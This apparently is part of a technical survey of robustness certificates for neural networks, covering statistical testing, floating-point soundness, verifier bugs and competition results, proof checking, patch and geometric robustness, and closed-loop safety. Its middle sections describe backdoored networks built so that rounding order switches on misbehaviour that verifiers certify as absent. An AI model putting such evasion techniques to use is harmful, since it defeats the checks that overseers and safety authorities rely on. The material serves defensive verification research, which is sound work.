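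Levy and Perl propose to certify a failure rate of 10^-9 at 99% confidence, and point out that Hoeffding's inequality lets the developer calculate the necessary sample size in advance. They don't give the number. For a margin of t and an error probability of α, the inequality requires

n = ln(1/α) / (2·t²)

With t at 10^-9 and α at 0.01, n is about 2.3 × 10^18. At 10,000 images a second, the test would take around 7 million years. Hoeffding's inequality needs so many samples because it makes no use of the fact that failures are rare. The simpler method of requiring a run of trials without any failure needs far fewer:

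| Failure rate to confirm at 99% confidence | Trials without a failure | Samples under Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 459 | 23,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 | 2.3 million |
| 1 in a million | 4.6 million | 2.3 trillion |
| 1 in a billion | 4.6 billion | 2.3 × 10^18 |

In gRoMA, each sample is a separate image from the category, so the shortage of images discussed earlier for medical scans also affects the last row.

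Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with an automatic braking system that has to recognise pedestrians despite glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise. They call this a proof of concept, but report no network, images, sample size or measured failure rate. They also compare a failure rate per image with a limit of 10^-9 per operating hour. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 in an hour, so the limit per image might need to be far stricter.

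The certificate does not cover attacks, and random testing is a poor guide to them. Levy and Perl acknowledge that even without an attacker, random samples can miss a small region of inputs where the network fails badly.

If the scores are not normally distributed, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of disturbances until the scores are. For text, this could mean testing replaced words instead of spelling mistakes. That weakens the main idea of the proposal, because the authority is supposed to choose ε according to what happens in real use, and users make spelling mistakes however the scores are distributed.

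Verifiers can now answer some questions about networks with more than 100 million parameters, so their claim that complete verification is unworkable beyond a few thousand neurons is also out of date. They are right that complete verification needs the network's weights, which a company may refuse to share.

An advantage of sampling is that RoMA only has to run the network and read its confidence scores, so an outside laboratory could test a product without learning how it works, and repeat the test after each update. The results can also show differences between categories that an overall average hides. Levy and Katz found that random changes caused confident errors more than four times as often for cats as for trucks. They suggest that an authority could set a stricter limit for stop signs than for parking signs.

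The most useful part of the proposal is the publicly stated failure rate. It requires the authority to decide how much risk is acceptable before the developer has any results, and it gives the test a clear pass or fail. An authority could get the same benefits without RoMA by fixing δ and ε in the same way and having a laboratory count failures directly, which doesn't require assuming a bell curve. Direct counting is practical for a limit of 1 in 1,000, but not for 1 in a billion.

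### The five certificates compared

The table assumes that the software works correctly and that the certificate applies to the exact system in use.

| Certificate | What it guarantees | Against whom | How certain | Access needed | Who can recheck it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete verification | No input in the perturbation set changes the answer; otherwise gives a counterexample | Any attacker limited to that set | Certain, but may time out | Weights | Anyone able to run the network can check a counterexample; checking a proof takes the weights and often long computation |
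| Bound propagation alone | The same when it finds a proof; nothing when the result is "unknown" | Any attacker limited to that set | Certain | Weights | Anyone with the weights, usually quickly |
| Lipschitz | The answer stays the same within a distance of margin / K | Any attacker limited to that distance, usually L2 | Certain | Weights to compute K, then only the output scores | Anyone with the weights can recompute K; anyone with K and the scores can check a decision |
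| Randomized smoothing | The smoothed classifier's vote stays the same within radius R | Any attacker limited to that L2 distance | At a stated confidence, often 99.9% per input | Ability to run the network many times | Anyone with the same access, though the radius varies slightly between runs |
| Statistical (RoMA and gRoMA) | Confident errors under random disturbances are no more frequent than δ | Nobody who chooses the disturbance; random events only | At a stated confidence, if the scores are normal and the samples representative | Ability to run the network and read its confidence scores | Anyone with the same access, sampling rules and representative inputs |

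## Can a robustness certificate be wrong?

A certificate can be false even when the theory behind it is correct. Most proofs describe a network that calculates with exact numbers, but the computer in a product rounds nearly every result. The verifier can also contain bugs, as large programs do. Researchers have obtained false certificates in both ways. A verifier can write out its proof for a smaller program to check, which guards against bugs in the verifier but not against rounding in the product.

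### The network that runs is not quite the network in the proof

Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits and the 64-bit format keeps 53. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2^24 + 1 needs 25 binary digits, so the computer rounds it to 2^24. Subtracting 2^24 then gives 0, while the same calculation in 64-bit arithmetic gives 1.

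The order of additions can also change the result of a calculation. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 can give 0, but 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. Each unit of a network adds up many products, in an order that depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the network handles at once. On parallel hardware, the order can even change from one run to the next.

Many verifiers account for rounding only in their own calculations, which guarantees that their bounds contain the output the network would produce without rounding. *No Soundness in the Real World* proves that these bounds can still miss the deployed network's output, because adding the same numbers in a different order can give a result outside them.

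To test this on real verifiers, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity hid backdoors in a network that recognises handwritten digits. One backdoor relies on a unit that adds 512 ones, then adds 2^53, then subtracts it. In that order, the result is 512. If the computer starts with 2^53, it rounds away each 1 and gets 0, which switches the backdoor on. The network classifies 98.11% of test images correctly with the backdoor off and 0.11% with it on.

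They built two networks whose behavior depends on the precision of the arithmetic and three whose behavior depends on the order of additions. They ran the latter three in eight environments, covering every combination of two software libraries, two types of processor and two batch sizes. With one library on a graphics processor, the first of these three networks scored 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them ten at a time.

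They then gave the networks to eight verifiers in ten configurations, with 100 images each. The verifiers included MIPVerify, the mixed-integer tool by Tjeng and colleagues, and β-CROWN, which α,β-CROWN builds on.

| Backdoor | Environments that switched it on | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Any with the targeted precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order, version 1 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
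| Order, version 2 | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order, version 3 (the 512 ones) | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

Every configuration caught version 1 because the exact network also misbehaves in that version. Four caught version 2, but only by luck, since their methods do not guarantee detection. No environment triggered version 3, so it is weaker evidence of a practical danger than the other backdoors, although a different device might add the numbers in the order that triggers it.

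Jia and Rinard had already shown in 2021 that a network can misclassify an input close to one that a verifier had declared robust, but their attack works only if the verifier and the product use different numerical precisions. Also in 2021, Zombori and colleagues built a backdoored network that exploits rounding errors in the verifier's optimisation software. In the 2025 tests, three of the eight verifier configurations that could run this network gave wrong results for it. More careful arithmetic in the verifier would stop the attack by Zombori and colleagues but not the newer attacks, which depend on arithmetic in the product.

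All the backdoors require an attacker who controls the network's weights, so they are a much greater concern when a manufacturer buys or downloads a network than when it trains its own.

Szász and colleagues identify conditions under which bounds would hold, but they don't offer a verifier that solves the problem. If the product always performs the same operations in the same order, a verifier can follow that order, using the same precision and rounding. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers in steps of equal size and makes rounding errors easier to limit. A third approach is to verify the program that runs the network instead of the network's mathematical description. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 pieces of network code with known answers for testing tools that attempt this.

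### Lipschitz certificates fail too

A Lipschitz certificate usually understates how robust a network is, because the constant K overestimates how fast the margin can change. The difference might be large enough to cover rounding errors. Murray (2026) tested this on the certifier by Tobler and colleagues in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. The certifier seemed a good candidate because it calculates in exact fractions and its developers had proved its code correct.

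For each of three image networks, Murray found 30 certified inputs with a counterexample within the certified distance. However, the certified distances were between about 4 × 10^-8 and 2 × 10^-6, far too small to matter in practice. A search over ordinary test images found no false certificates at the distances normally used for these networks, such as an L2 distance of 0.3 for handwritten digits.

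Murray then changed the digit network's weights so that it adds 1,000,000 to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracts the effect again in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes practically cancel out, and K stays the same because adding a constant does not affect how fast the output changes. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so 0.3 becomes 1,000,000.3125 when the million is added and 0.3125 when it is subtracted. These rounding errors add up across the layer.

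The altered network classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier still issued robustness certificates for 9,549 of 10,000 images at a distance of 0.3. Murray found counterexamples to 24 of those certificates. The same change produced 204 false certificates (2.5% of the total) for a network that classifies clothing and 370 (7.9%) for a CIFAR-10 network. The search could have missed other false certificates.

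A larger K would not repair the certificate. The allowance K·ε shrinks to nothing as ε gets smaller, but a rounding error can stay the same size however close two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps K and adds a separate allowance for rounding. Let D be the most that rounding can change the margin at any input within distance ε. In simplified form, the new check is:

computed margin at x > K·ε + 2·D

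Moving the input lowers the exact margin by at most K·ε, and at each of the two inputs, rounding can make the computed margin differ from the exact one by up to D. If the condition holds, the computed margin at the altered input is still positive. Murray bounds the rounding error layer by layer and must also rule out overflow, which occurs when a value is too large for the format. The altered network fails the check because its D is too large.

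The repaired certifier rejected every certificate that Murray had shown to be false. It takes milliseconds per image and certified almost as many images as the original on every network except the CIFAR-10 one. On that network, comparing the 32-bit outputs with those from a more precise run gave a smaller D and recovered most of the lost certificates. The repair applies to fully connected networks with ReLU or similar activation functions, on hardware that follows the standard rounding rules.

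Murray checked the theory with Rocq, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof. The certifier used in the experiments is a separate Python program without such a proof, so a bug in it could still produce a false certificate.

### Bugs that turn into false proofs

Ordinary programming mistakes can do more damage than rounding. Tobler and colleagues found two such mistakes in an earlier Lipschitz certifier by Leino and colleagues. Tobler's group exploited the first by repeatedly halving the weights in one layer of a digit network and doubling those in the next, which leaves the network's answers unchanged. The certifier then computed a K that was far too small and reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an L2 distance of 1.58. Among the 10,000 test images, the group found adversarial examples for 8,682 that the certifier had declared robust.

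The second bug affected inputs for which all classes have the same score. The certifier marked these inputs as robust at any distance, although even a tiny change can break the tie. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such inputs.

The 2026 verification competition gives an idea of how common wrong answers are. Ladner and colleagues list these totals for the main track:

| Tool | Correct answers | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
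|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |

The last column includes invalid or missing counterexamples as well as false proofs. For example, Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid.

Each wrong answer loses 150 points, as many as 15 correct answers earn. NeuralSAT made 86 of its 94 errors on the tiny sentence classifiers. Its 963 correct answers there earned 9,630 points, but the errors lost it 12,900, which reduced its score on that benchmark to zero. Without the penalties, it would have come third overall instead of fourth.

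The penalty can deter false proofs only if someone detects them, and for most questions nobody knows the right answer in advance. A valid counterexample from another tool exposes a false proof, but if no tool finds one, the false proof earns full points.

Two results show how weak this safeguard is. ACT's 200 doubtful proofs gave it the top score on the benchmark of small vision transformers, because no tool refuted any of them. SobolBox estimates a network's range of outputs from samples, and its developer states that its "proved" answers are unsound. The organisers still credited it with 204 proofs. On the image generators, they credited it with nine, one more than any other tool.

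Some benchmarks are designed to catch false proofs, including SoundnessBench, which contains properties with hidden counterexamples that standard attacks have difficulty finding. α,β-CROWN answered 59 of its 60 questions correctly, and the remaining one was its only recorded error in the main track. ACT tests its computed bounds by running the network on sample inputs and checking that the values fall within them. It still had ten recorded errors, since passing this test doesn't prove that a bound is right.

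### When does a counterexample count?

A counterexample is easier to check than a proof, but rounding complicates the check. In earlier competitions, organisers accepted a counterexample if it came within a small tolerance of violating the specification. Two tools could therefore give contradictory answers and both be right, because one had proved the original property and the other had found a counterexample that was valid only with the tolerance.

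Since 2026, the input has to satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers ignore the output the tool reports and run the network themselves, with fixed software versions on an ordinary processor. If the result violates the property exactly, the counterexample also refutes any other tool's proof. If it only comes within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample does not count against other tools' proofs.

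Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their reference run also uses floating-point arithmetic. In a borderline case, a valid proof about the exact network could be rejected because of a counterexample that only rounding produces. An authority that cares about the product should probably accept that outcome if the reference run uses the product's own software and hardware.

### Does a verifier's pedigree matter?

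Vibecheck had no recorded errors, although its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. NeuralSAT, which is based on a series of published papers, had 94. Vibecheck is more closely comparable to nnenum, which had 58 errors, because the same group at Stony Brook University entered them both.

These results are a good argument against trusting a verifier because of who wrote it or how long it has existed, but a much weaker argument for trusting Vibecheck. A false proof can be exposed only where the property is actually violated. Vibecheck found valid counterexamples to 1,161 violated properties, so its ability to avoid false proofs was tested mainly on the violated properties for which it found none. Comparing its results with α,β-CROWN's on each benchmark shows at least 22 such properties. Vibecheck didn't claim to prove any of them, which is encouraging, but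 22 cases cannot establish that all 1,947 of its reported proofs are correct.

Murray also used AI tools throughout, including for the Rocq proofs. The use of AI matters less for the proofs, because Rocq checks every step regardless of who wrote it. A person has to review only the definitions, the assumptions and the statement of the theorem. Verifiers can offer similar assurance if they produce proofs that another program can check.

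### How a verifier can show its work

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes how to do this for Marabou, a verifier developed from Reluplex. The proof records every split and, for each remaining case, a short calculation showing that the case contains no counterexample.

The earlier two-ReLU example needs only one split. Its margin is 0.6 − h1 + 2·h2, where h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(x − 0.5). A counterexample would be an input with a margin of 0 or less.

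- If h1 is inactive, it equals 0, so a counterexample requires 0.6 + 2·h2 ≤ 0. Since h2 ≥ 0, this would mean 0.6 ≤ 0, which is impossible.
- If h1 is active, it equals x, so a counterexample requires 0.6 − x + 2·h2 ≤ 0. A ReLU's output is never below zero or below its input, so h2 ≥ 0 and h2 ≥ x − 0.5. Adding these two conditions gives 2·h2 ≥ x − 0.5. Substituting this into the requirement leaves 0.1 ≤ 0, which is also impossible.

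The written proof consists of the split into cases and the numbers to multiply the conditions by before adding them up. These multipliers are 2 in the first case, and 1 and 1 in the second. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear conditions has no solution. The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility and then does the arithmetic. It doesn't have to search for anything, so it can be far simpler than the verifier.

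Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, designed a proof format that works with several verifiers. It leaves out the multipliers and lists only the cases, here "h1 inactive" and "h1 active". Their checker writes each case as a mixed-integer program and uses an optimiser to confirm that the program has no solution. They report that the checker has about 800 lines of code, compared with about 20,000 for α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT.

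Duong and colleagues added the format to α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou, and tested it on 400 problems involving 16 networks, the largest with 1.7 million parameters. In their two sets of results, the checker confirmed 93.7% and 99.4% of the proofs. An unconfirmed proof may still be correct, but an authority could not rely on it. α,β-CROWN's proofs contained an average of 230 cases and NeuralSAT's 95, although each NeuralSAT case was harder to check. On 54 problems that Marabou had solved, the checker took at most 38 seconds per problem, compared with 785 seconds for Marabou's own checker.

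Proofs of this kind can become very large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents methods for removing facts that the verifier derived but did not need. The best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but verification took 7% to 20% longer. A newer verifier, described in *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025), writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for logic solvers, so an existing independent checker can read them. The verifier produced valid proofs in "the vast majority of cases".

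Producing a proof also slows verification because the verifier may have to switch off some of its shortcuts. One such shortcut is abstraction, which merges units with similar ranges into a smaller network whose possible outputs include all those of the original. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose proving separately that the smaller network has the property and that its possible outputs include all those of the original. They expect shorter proofs but left the evaluation to later work, so they report no success rates or running times.

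### Proving the program itself correct

Developers can prove that the certifier never gives a wrong answer, instead of checking each answer. Tobler and colleagues did this in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check that code meets its specification. Their proof rules out both bugs in the earlier certifier and a flaw in its method. That method estimated how much each layer can stretch distances, but didn't guarantee that the estimate was high enough.

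They could do this because a Lipschitz certifier is small. They estimate that proving a program correct takes about ten times as much effort as writing it, which makes the approach impractical for a large verifier that changes every year. Computing with exact fractions is also slow. Murray's version computes the same constants orders of magnitude faster by using 64-bit numbers and tracking the rounding error.

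Developers can combine the two approaches by proving a proof checker correct. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote one for Marabou's proofs in Imandra, a system for programming and proving theorems. Users of the checker don't need to trust Marabou, because the checker would reject a proof that resulted from a mistake in Marabou's search.

### What checking leaves uncovered

A proof checker is also a program that someone has to trust. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* proposes treating Marabou's original checker as trusted code because it mostly follows the cases and adds up conditions, and never divides. Duong and colleagues' checker relies on Gurobi, a commercial optimiser that several verifiers also use, so a fault in Gurobi could affect both the proof and the check. Duong and colleagues suggest using more than one optimiser.

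Checkers also cover fewer networks than verifiers do. The checker by Duong and colleagues handles fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs, which excludes vision transformers. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition, so for now its "proved" answers come without proofs.

Errors can also come from the file that states the property. Until 2026, the competition's specification language had no precisely defined syntax, so developers wrote their own programs to read it, and these differed in small ways. A verifier that misreads a specification can produce a valid proof of the wrong property. The 2026 version of the language has a formal grammar and shared software for reading it, which should make such mistakes less likely.

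Even a perfect checker would accept a proof about the network with the 512 ones, because in exact arithmetic the sum is always 512 and the backdoor stays off. If the product adds the numbers in a different order, it gives wrong answers even though the proof is still valid for the exact network. An authority would therefore need both a checked proof and a limit on how far rounding can change the outputs on the product's own hardware and software. The checked proof would at least reduce how much the authority has to trust the verifier, which matters in aviation, where tool qualification rules apply to software whose output nobody checks separately.

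## Does a correct certificate make a deployed system safe?

A system can be unsafe even if its certificate is free of bugs and rounding errors. The certificate covers only particular inputs and particular alterations to them. It also guarantees only that the network's answer stays the same, and that answer may be wrong.

### Inputs that nobody tested

Proofs of local robustness cover only the inputs close to chosen images, usually those in a test set. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) reports that, in a test set of handwritten digits, even the two most similar images are an L-infinity distance of 0.33 apart. With ε at 0.1, the perturbation sets around any two test images therefore don't touch, and a new handwritten digit will very probably lie outside all of them. Adding more test images still leaves gaps, and it takes time,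 although the paper's tool cut the average for a set of images from 13 hours to 5 by verifying similar images together.

*Global robustness* would cover every possible input. The obvious definition, that no small change ever alters the answer, cannot hold for a useful classifier. Somewhere between a 3 and an 8 the answer has to change, and two inputs on either side of that border can be as close as you like. Workable definitions therefore exempt uncertain answers. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, use this condition, where κ is a confidence threshold:

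for all x and x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε: if the network's confidence is at least κ on both, it gives both the same class

An earlier version, which required confidence on only one of the two inputs, turned out to be so strict that even networks that seem secure can fail it.

Global robustness is harder to prove because the verifier has to track two unknown inputs through the network together. Neither has to be close to a known image, so far fewer ReLUs can be shown to be always on or always off. The best earlier tool handled networks with up to 15 ReLUs. Athavale and colleagues' tool handles networks with 500 ReLUs, or with six layers of 50, and up to 561 inputs. That is enough for a network that recognises a person's movements from a wearable device, but not for one that processes camera images. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) applies branch and bound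 to the same kind of problem.

### Checking each decision in service

The run-time Lipschitz check described earlier provides a form of global robustness without any search, if the system abstains whenever an input fails the check. When an input passes with class A, the margin for A is positive at every input within ε, so the system either answers A or abstains on each of those inputs.

The certifier by Tobler and colleagues is also fast. It takes about 8 milliseconds per decision, whatever the size of the network, while other methods have median times from 10 milliseconds to 7.3 seconds on comparable networks. For comparison, a camera that takes 30 images a second has 33 milliseconds between images. Interval bounds can be even faster. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists a time of 0.017 milliseconds per image for one network on a GPU.

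Randomized smoothing is far too slow to use in service if every certificate needs 100,000 noisy copies of the input. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes a faster substitute. The developer computes full certificates for a set of calibration images, then tunes a quick check so that it seldom approves an image that the full certificate would reject. In service, the quick check needs only about 50 noisy copies. However, the limit on false approvals is an average over inputs like those in the calibration set. Attackers don't pick average inputs, so the quick check is better suited to ordinary disturbances than to attacks.

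### Patches, weather and camera movement

Run-time checks extend a certificate to new inputs, but not to new kinds of alteration. The difference between the perturbation set in a proof and the alterations that occur in use is often called the specification gap. Changing only the measure of distance can make this gap large. Cullen and colleagues show that an L2 certificate of radius r, for an image with d colour values, covers L-infinity changes only up to r/√d. For an ImageNet photograph, a radius of 1 guarantees nothing once every colour value can change by 0.7 on the 0–255 scale.

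Stickers need a different kind of certificate, because they change a few pixels completely. PatchCleanser, a method from 2022, covers parts of the picture with square masks, arranged so that at least one mask hides the sticker wherever it is. Suppose the network classifies the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. On the attacked image, it then answers correctly whenever a mask hides the sticker, whatever a second mask covers. If it answers wrongly under another mask, adding the one that hides the sticker corrects the answer. The defence keeps the answer that no second mask changes, so it always returns the correct one.

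*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser has a certified accuracy of 62.1% on ImageNet against a square patch covering 2% of the image. Traffic signs were much harder to certify. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) could certify only 1.7% to 4.8% of German signs with ordinarily trained networks, because a single mask can hide the digits that distinguish a speed limit of 30 from one of 80. Training on masked signs raised the best result to 60.0%, and the defended network still classified 93.7% of unaltered signs correctly.

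That guarantee covers one square patch on up to 2.4% of the pixels. The stop-sign attack described earlier used several stickers, so the guarantee would not have covered it. The defence may also have to run the network 666 times per image, or about 20,000 times a second for a camera that takes 30 images a second. The certificate also depends on the clean image, which a car never sees if the sticker is already on the sign. *MRCert* (2026) tries to certify images that already contain a patch.

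When a camera moves, geometry determines how all the pixels change together. The competition benchmark on indoor camera movement, described by Kaulen and colleagues, instead limits each pixel separately, so it includes images that no movement could produce. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) keeps the connection between pixels. For a flat scene, such as a road sign or a runway, it calculates each pixel's value from the camera's position, bounds that value with linear functions of the movement, and passes the bounds to a complete verifier.

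Their results reflect poorly on the networks, but not on the method. A classifier for telling pilots whether the runway is visible was certifiably robust on 16% of images for camera shifts of up to 10 centimetres, and on 1% for rotations of up to 1 degree. An aircraft on approach constantly moves more than that. Nobody had trained this classifier for robustness, so it may be possible to improve it. For the competition's traffic-sign networks, the verifier certified no image under any of six kinds of movement of up to 5 degrees or 1 metre, although 178 of the checks timed out.

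Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, applied bound propagation to weather and light. In a driving simulator, they rendered the same view once in clear conditions and once in fog, at night or in low sun. They then bounded the steering of small networks over every blend of the two pictures:

x(s) = x_clear + s·(x_fog − x_clear), for s between 0 and 1

Thousands of pixels change a great deal, but the strength s is the only unknown, so the verifier can split the range of s into small pieces. One calculation covered 133 positions along a road in minutes. In the reported results, checking only the clear and full-strength pictures would have passed a network whose worst steering came at an intermediate strength. A test drive in each of those two conditions would miss the same kind of failure.

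However, a half-and-half blend does not necessarily look like light fog. Ghalan and colleagues had already abandoned a physical formula for fog because the network reacted to it far more strongly than to the simulator's own fog, even though the formula reproduced the simulator's pictures fairly well. They left out rain because a blend of two fixed pictures can't represent its random movement.

*veriFIRE* (2026), a study of a wildfire detector, could not give the verifier the sensor manufacturer's formula for blur directly, so it trained a second network to imitate the formula and verified the two networks joined together. The proof therefore covers the imitation, and the study argues that its difference from the formula is negligible compared with the sensor's noise. That may well be right, but the argument rests on measurement, so an authority would have to assess it separately from the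 proof.

*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) uses training images to define the alterations. For each input, the method finds the 500 most similar training images and adds noise only in the directions in which those images vary. With σ at 0.5, a network that detects smiles reached a certified accuracy of 92%, compared with 45% under ordinary smoothing. The two percentages describe regions of different shapes and sizes, so they aren't directly comparable. The method gives no guarantee for changes outside the sampled directions, however small, so it is unsuitable against attackers.

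### Robustly wrong

A network can be perfectly stable and still wrong. Cullen and colleagues base their case against current certificates on this point. They imagine a classifier that returns the same class for every input with 75% of the votes. Although useless, it would have a certified radius of about 0.34 at every input under randomized smoothing with σ = 0.5.

Research papers exclude certified wrong answers by counting only correct ones in certified accuracy, but a deployed system has no list of correct answers to check against. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports results for one method of certifying that a system will detect patches. The method certified 72.7% of ImageNet pictures, but only 70.1% were both certified and correctly classified, so about one certificate in 28 accompanied a wrong answer.

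An attacked image can also receive a certificate if the attacker moves it far enough into the wrong class. Cullen and colleagues call this "detection without distinction", meaning that certificates can't be used to tell clean inputs from manipulated ones. In their view, the only reliable signal is a missing certificate. They add that certificates show an attacker where not to search, so only people with trusted access to the model should see them.

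The first part of this objection is weaker than it seems. If a system accepts only answers certified to a distance ε, and an attacker changes an image by at most ε, then the original image lies inside the certified region and gets the same answer. A wrong certified answer therefore means that the attacker exceeded ε or that the network was also wrong about the original. Both can happen, but the first depends on the choice of ε and the second on the network's ordinary accuracy.

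The complaint about missing criteria is harder to answer. A buyer comparing certification schemes will rarely find their memory use, running time and scope for parallel computing reported on the same terms. Smoothing runs the network many times but can spread the runs over many machines, while bound propagation may need only one pass but much more memory. The annual verification competition compares verifiers fairly, but leaves out smoothing and Lipschitz methods. Even the radius means little by itself, because a distance of 2 from an image might include no other realistic images or all of them.

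Cullen and colleagues worry most about the word "guarantee". People who hear it may drop other protections or stop improving the model, which would make the certificate "security theater". They consider the objection that any improvement is worth having, but argue that the way certificates are presented makes a false sense of security likely. They draw on experience with privacy guarantees but don't report a case in which a robustness certificate had this effect, so their concern remains a prediction.

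A better reply is that a limited claim that is true and checkable is worth more than a broad one nobody can refute. A test could refute the claim "No change of up to 2 steps per colour value alters the correct answer on these 10,000 images", but no test could refute "Our camera system is robust". The manufacturer can also include in the specification most of the limits that Cullen and colleagues list, such as the images, the distance measure and what the system does with uncertified inputs. An authority can then forbid the manufacturer from advertising anything broader. This reply addresses the worry about misplaced trust reasonably well where an authority reads the specification, but much less well where a customer reads only the brochure. It also doesn't show that the limited claim concerns an important risk.

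### From one answer to a moving machine

Even a correct and stable answer may not prevent an accident. Katz and colleagues left open whether an aircraft that followed the ACAS Xu networks' advice would avoid a collision. *Closed-loop verification* addresses such questions by joining the network to a mathematical model of the machine it controls. A verification tool starts from a range of positions and speeds, bounds the commands the network could give, and computes every state the machine could reach before the next command. It repeats this up to a set time limit and checks that no reachable state is unsafe.

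*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of four such tools on 12 problems. In one, a car travels at about 30 metres per second behind another that suddenly slows down. For the next five seconds, it has to keep a distance of at least 10 metres plus however far it travels in 1.4 seconds, or about 52 metres in total at that speed. All four tools proved that it does, each in less than four seconds. But the network receives the distance as a number, so the proof doesn't cover the hardest part for a car that has to judge distance from camera images, which is getting that number right.

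Another problem is that the verdict on small networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend depends on how the pilot is assumed to respond. Two tools proved that an aircraft descending at 19.5 feet per second stays clear of an intruder even if the pilot always chooses the least favourable of the permitted accelerations. At 22.5 feet per second, the aircraft gets too close under the same assumption. If the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, the aircraft stays clear at 22.5 feet per second but not at 25.5.

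A certificate also depends on assumptions about timing. Three of four tools proved that a network controlling a pendulum meets its specification when it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, which models continuous updates, found that the same network fails.

Robustness does help with these proofs. One tool needed 412 seconds to verify an ordinarily trained controller that steers a robot around an obstacle, but 2.3 seconds for one trained to tolerate uncertainty about its position. The networks are small, though, with at most about a thousand neurons and 12 inputs. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) explains that the computation needed to find reachable states rises steeply with the number of quantities that describe the system. Industry therefore relies largely on simulating samples, which cannot prove safety.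 To reduce this computation, the paper's method also works backwards from the unsafe states to those that could lead to them.

Ghalan and colleagues link camera images to the vehicle's movement with a simpler calculation. If a car with wheelbase L travels at speed v and its steering is off by a small angle Δ for T seconds, it drifts sideways by

y = v²·T²·Δ / (2L)

At 20 miles per hour, the simulated car had 0.67 metres to spare on each side of its lane. The allowed steering error is about 0.84 degrees, which corresponds to a T of about 1.85 seconds. The verifier's steering bounds can be compared with that limit. The bounds are proved, but T was fitted to earlier simulated drives, so the conclusion that a small steering error keeps the car in its lane rests on an experiment.

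### Monitors and fallbacks

A run-time monitor checks a system during use and triggers a fallback when it detects a possible problem. It might compare camera and radar data, detect that a pedestrian has disappeared between two frames, or flag an image unlike the training data. The fallback might slow the car, warn the driver or switch to a simpler controller.

Some engineers would rather spend money on monitors than on robustness proofs, because a monitor can catch a failure whatever its cause, while a certificate rules out only one cause. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5% of a camera's dangerous misses come from disturbances inside the certified set, and that a monitor catches half of all dangerous misses. Even a perfect certificate would then prevent at most 5% of the misses, compared with 50% for the monitor. The certificate's actual share may well be low, since the evidence that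 small deliberate changes cause harm in practice is weak.

But the monitor's 50% is difficult to establish. It depends on the monitor working when the network fails, and Butler and Finelli's objection to claims of independence applies here too. For example, a parked van can hide a pedestrian from both the camera and the radar. False alarms are also dangerous, since a car that brakes unnecessarily can cause a collision behind it.

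For most systems, the argument for monitors still seems stronger, but it also suggests that verification would be better used on monitors and fallback controllers. A run-time margin check is a monitor with a proven property. Closed-loop tools can handle a fallback controller with a handful of inputs, but a camera network is too large for them. Proving the fallback safe may therefore reduce risk more than proving robustness on a few more images.

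### A safety argument for a braking camera

A safety argument, or safety case, divides a claim about a whole system into steps and gives evidence for each. For example, a car travelling at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h) might have to stop for a pedestrian who comes into view 30 metres ahead. Levy and Perl's braking example had no measurements, and these figures are also invented, but they make it possible to work through the argument.

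If the system needs 0.3 seconds to react and the brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, the stopping distance is

14 × 0.3 + 14² / (2 × 7) = 4.2 + 14 = 18.2 metres

The claim that the car stops in time then depends on these steps:

| Step | Evidence | Does a robustness certificate support it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The car stops within 18.2 metres of a detection | Brake tests | No |
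| 2. The camera shows the pedestrian at 30 metres throughout the operational design domain, the stated conditions of use | Camera tests in those conditions | No |
| 3. The network recognises pedestrians in ordinary pictures | Tests on new, labelled road images | No |
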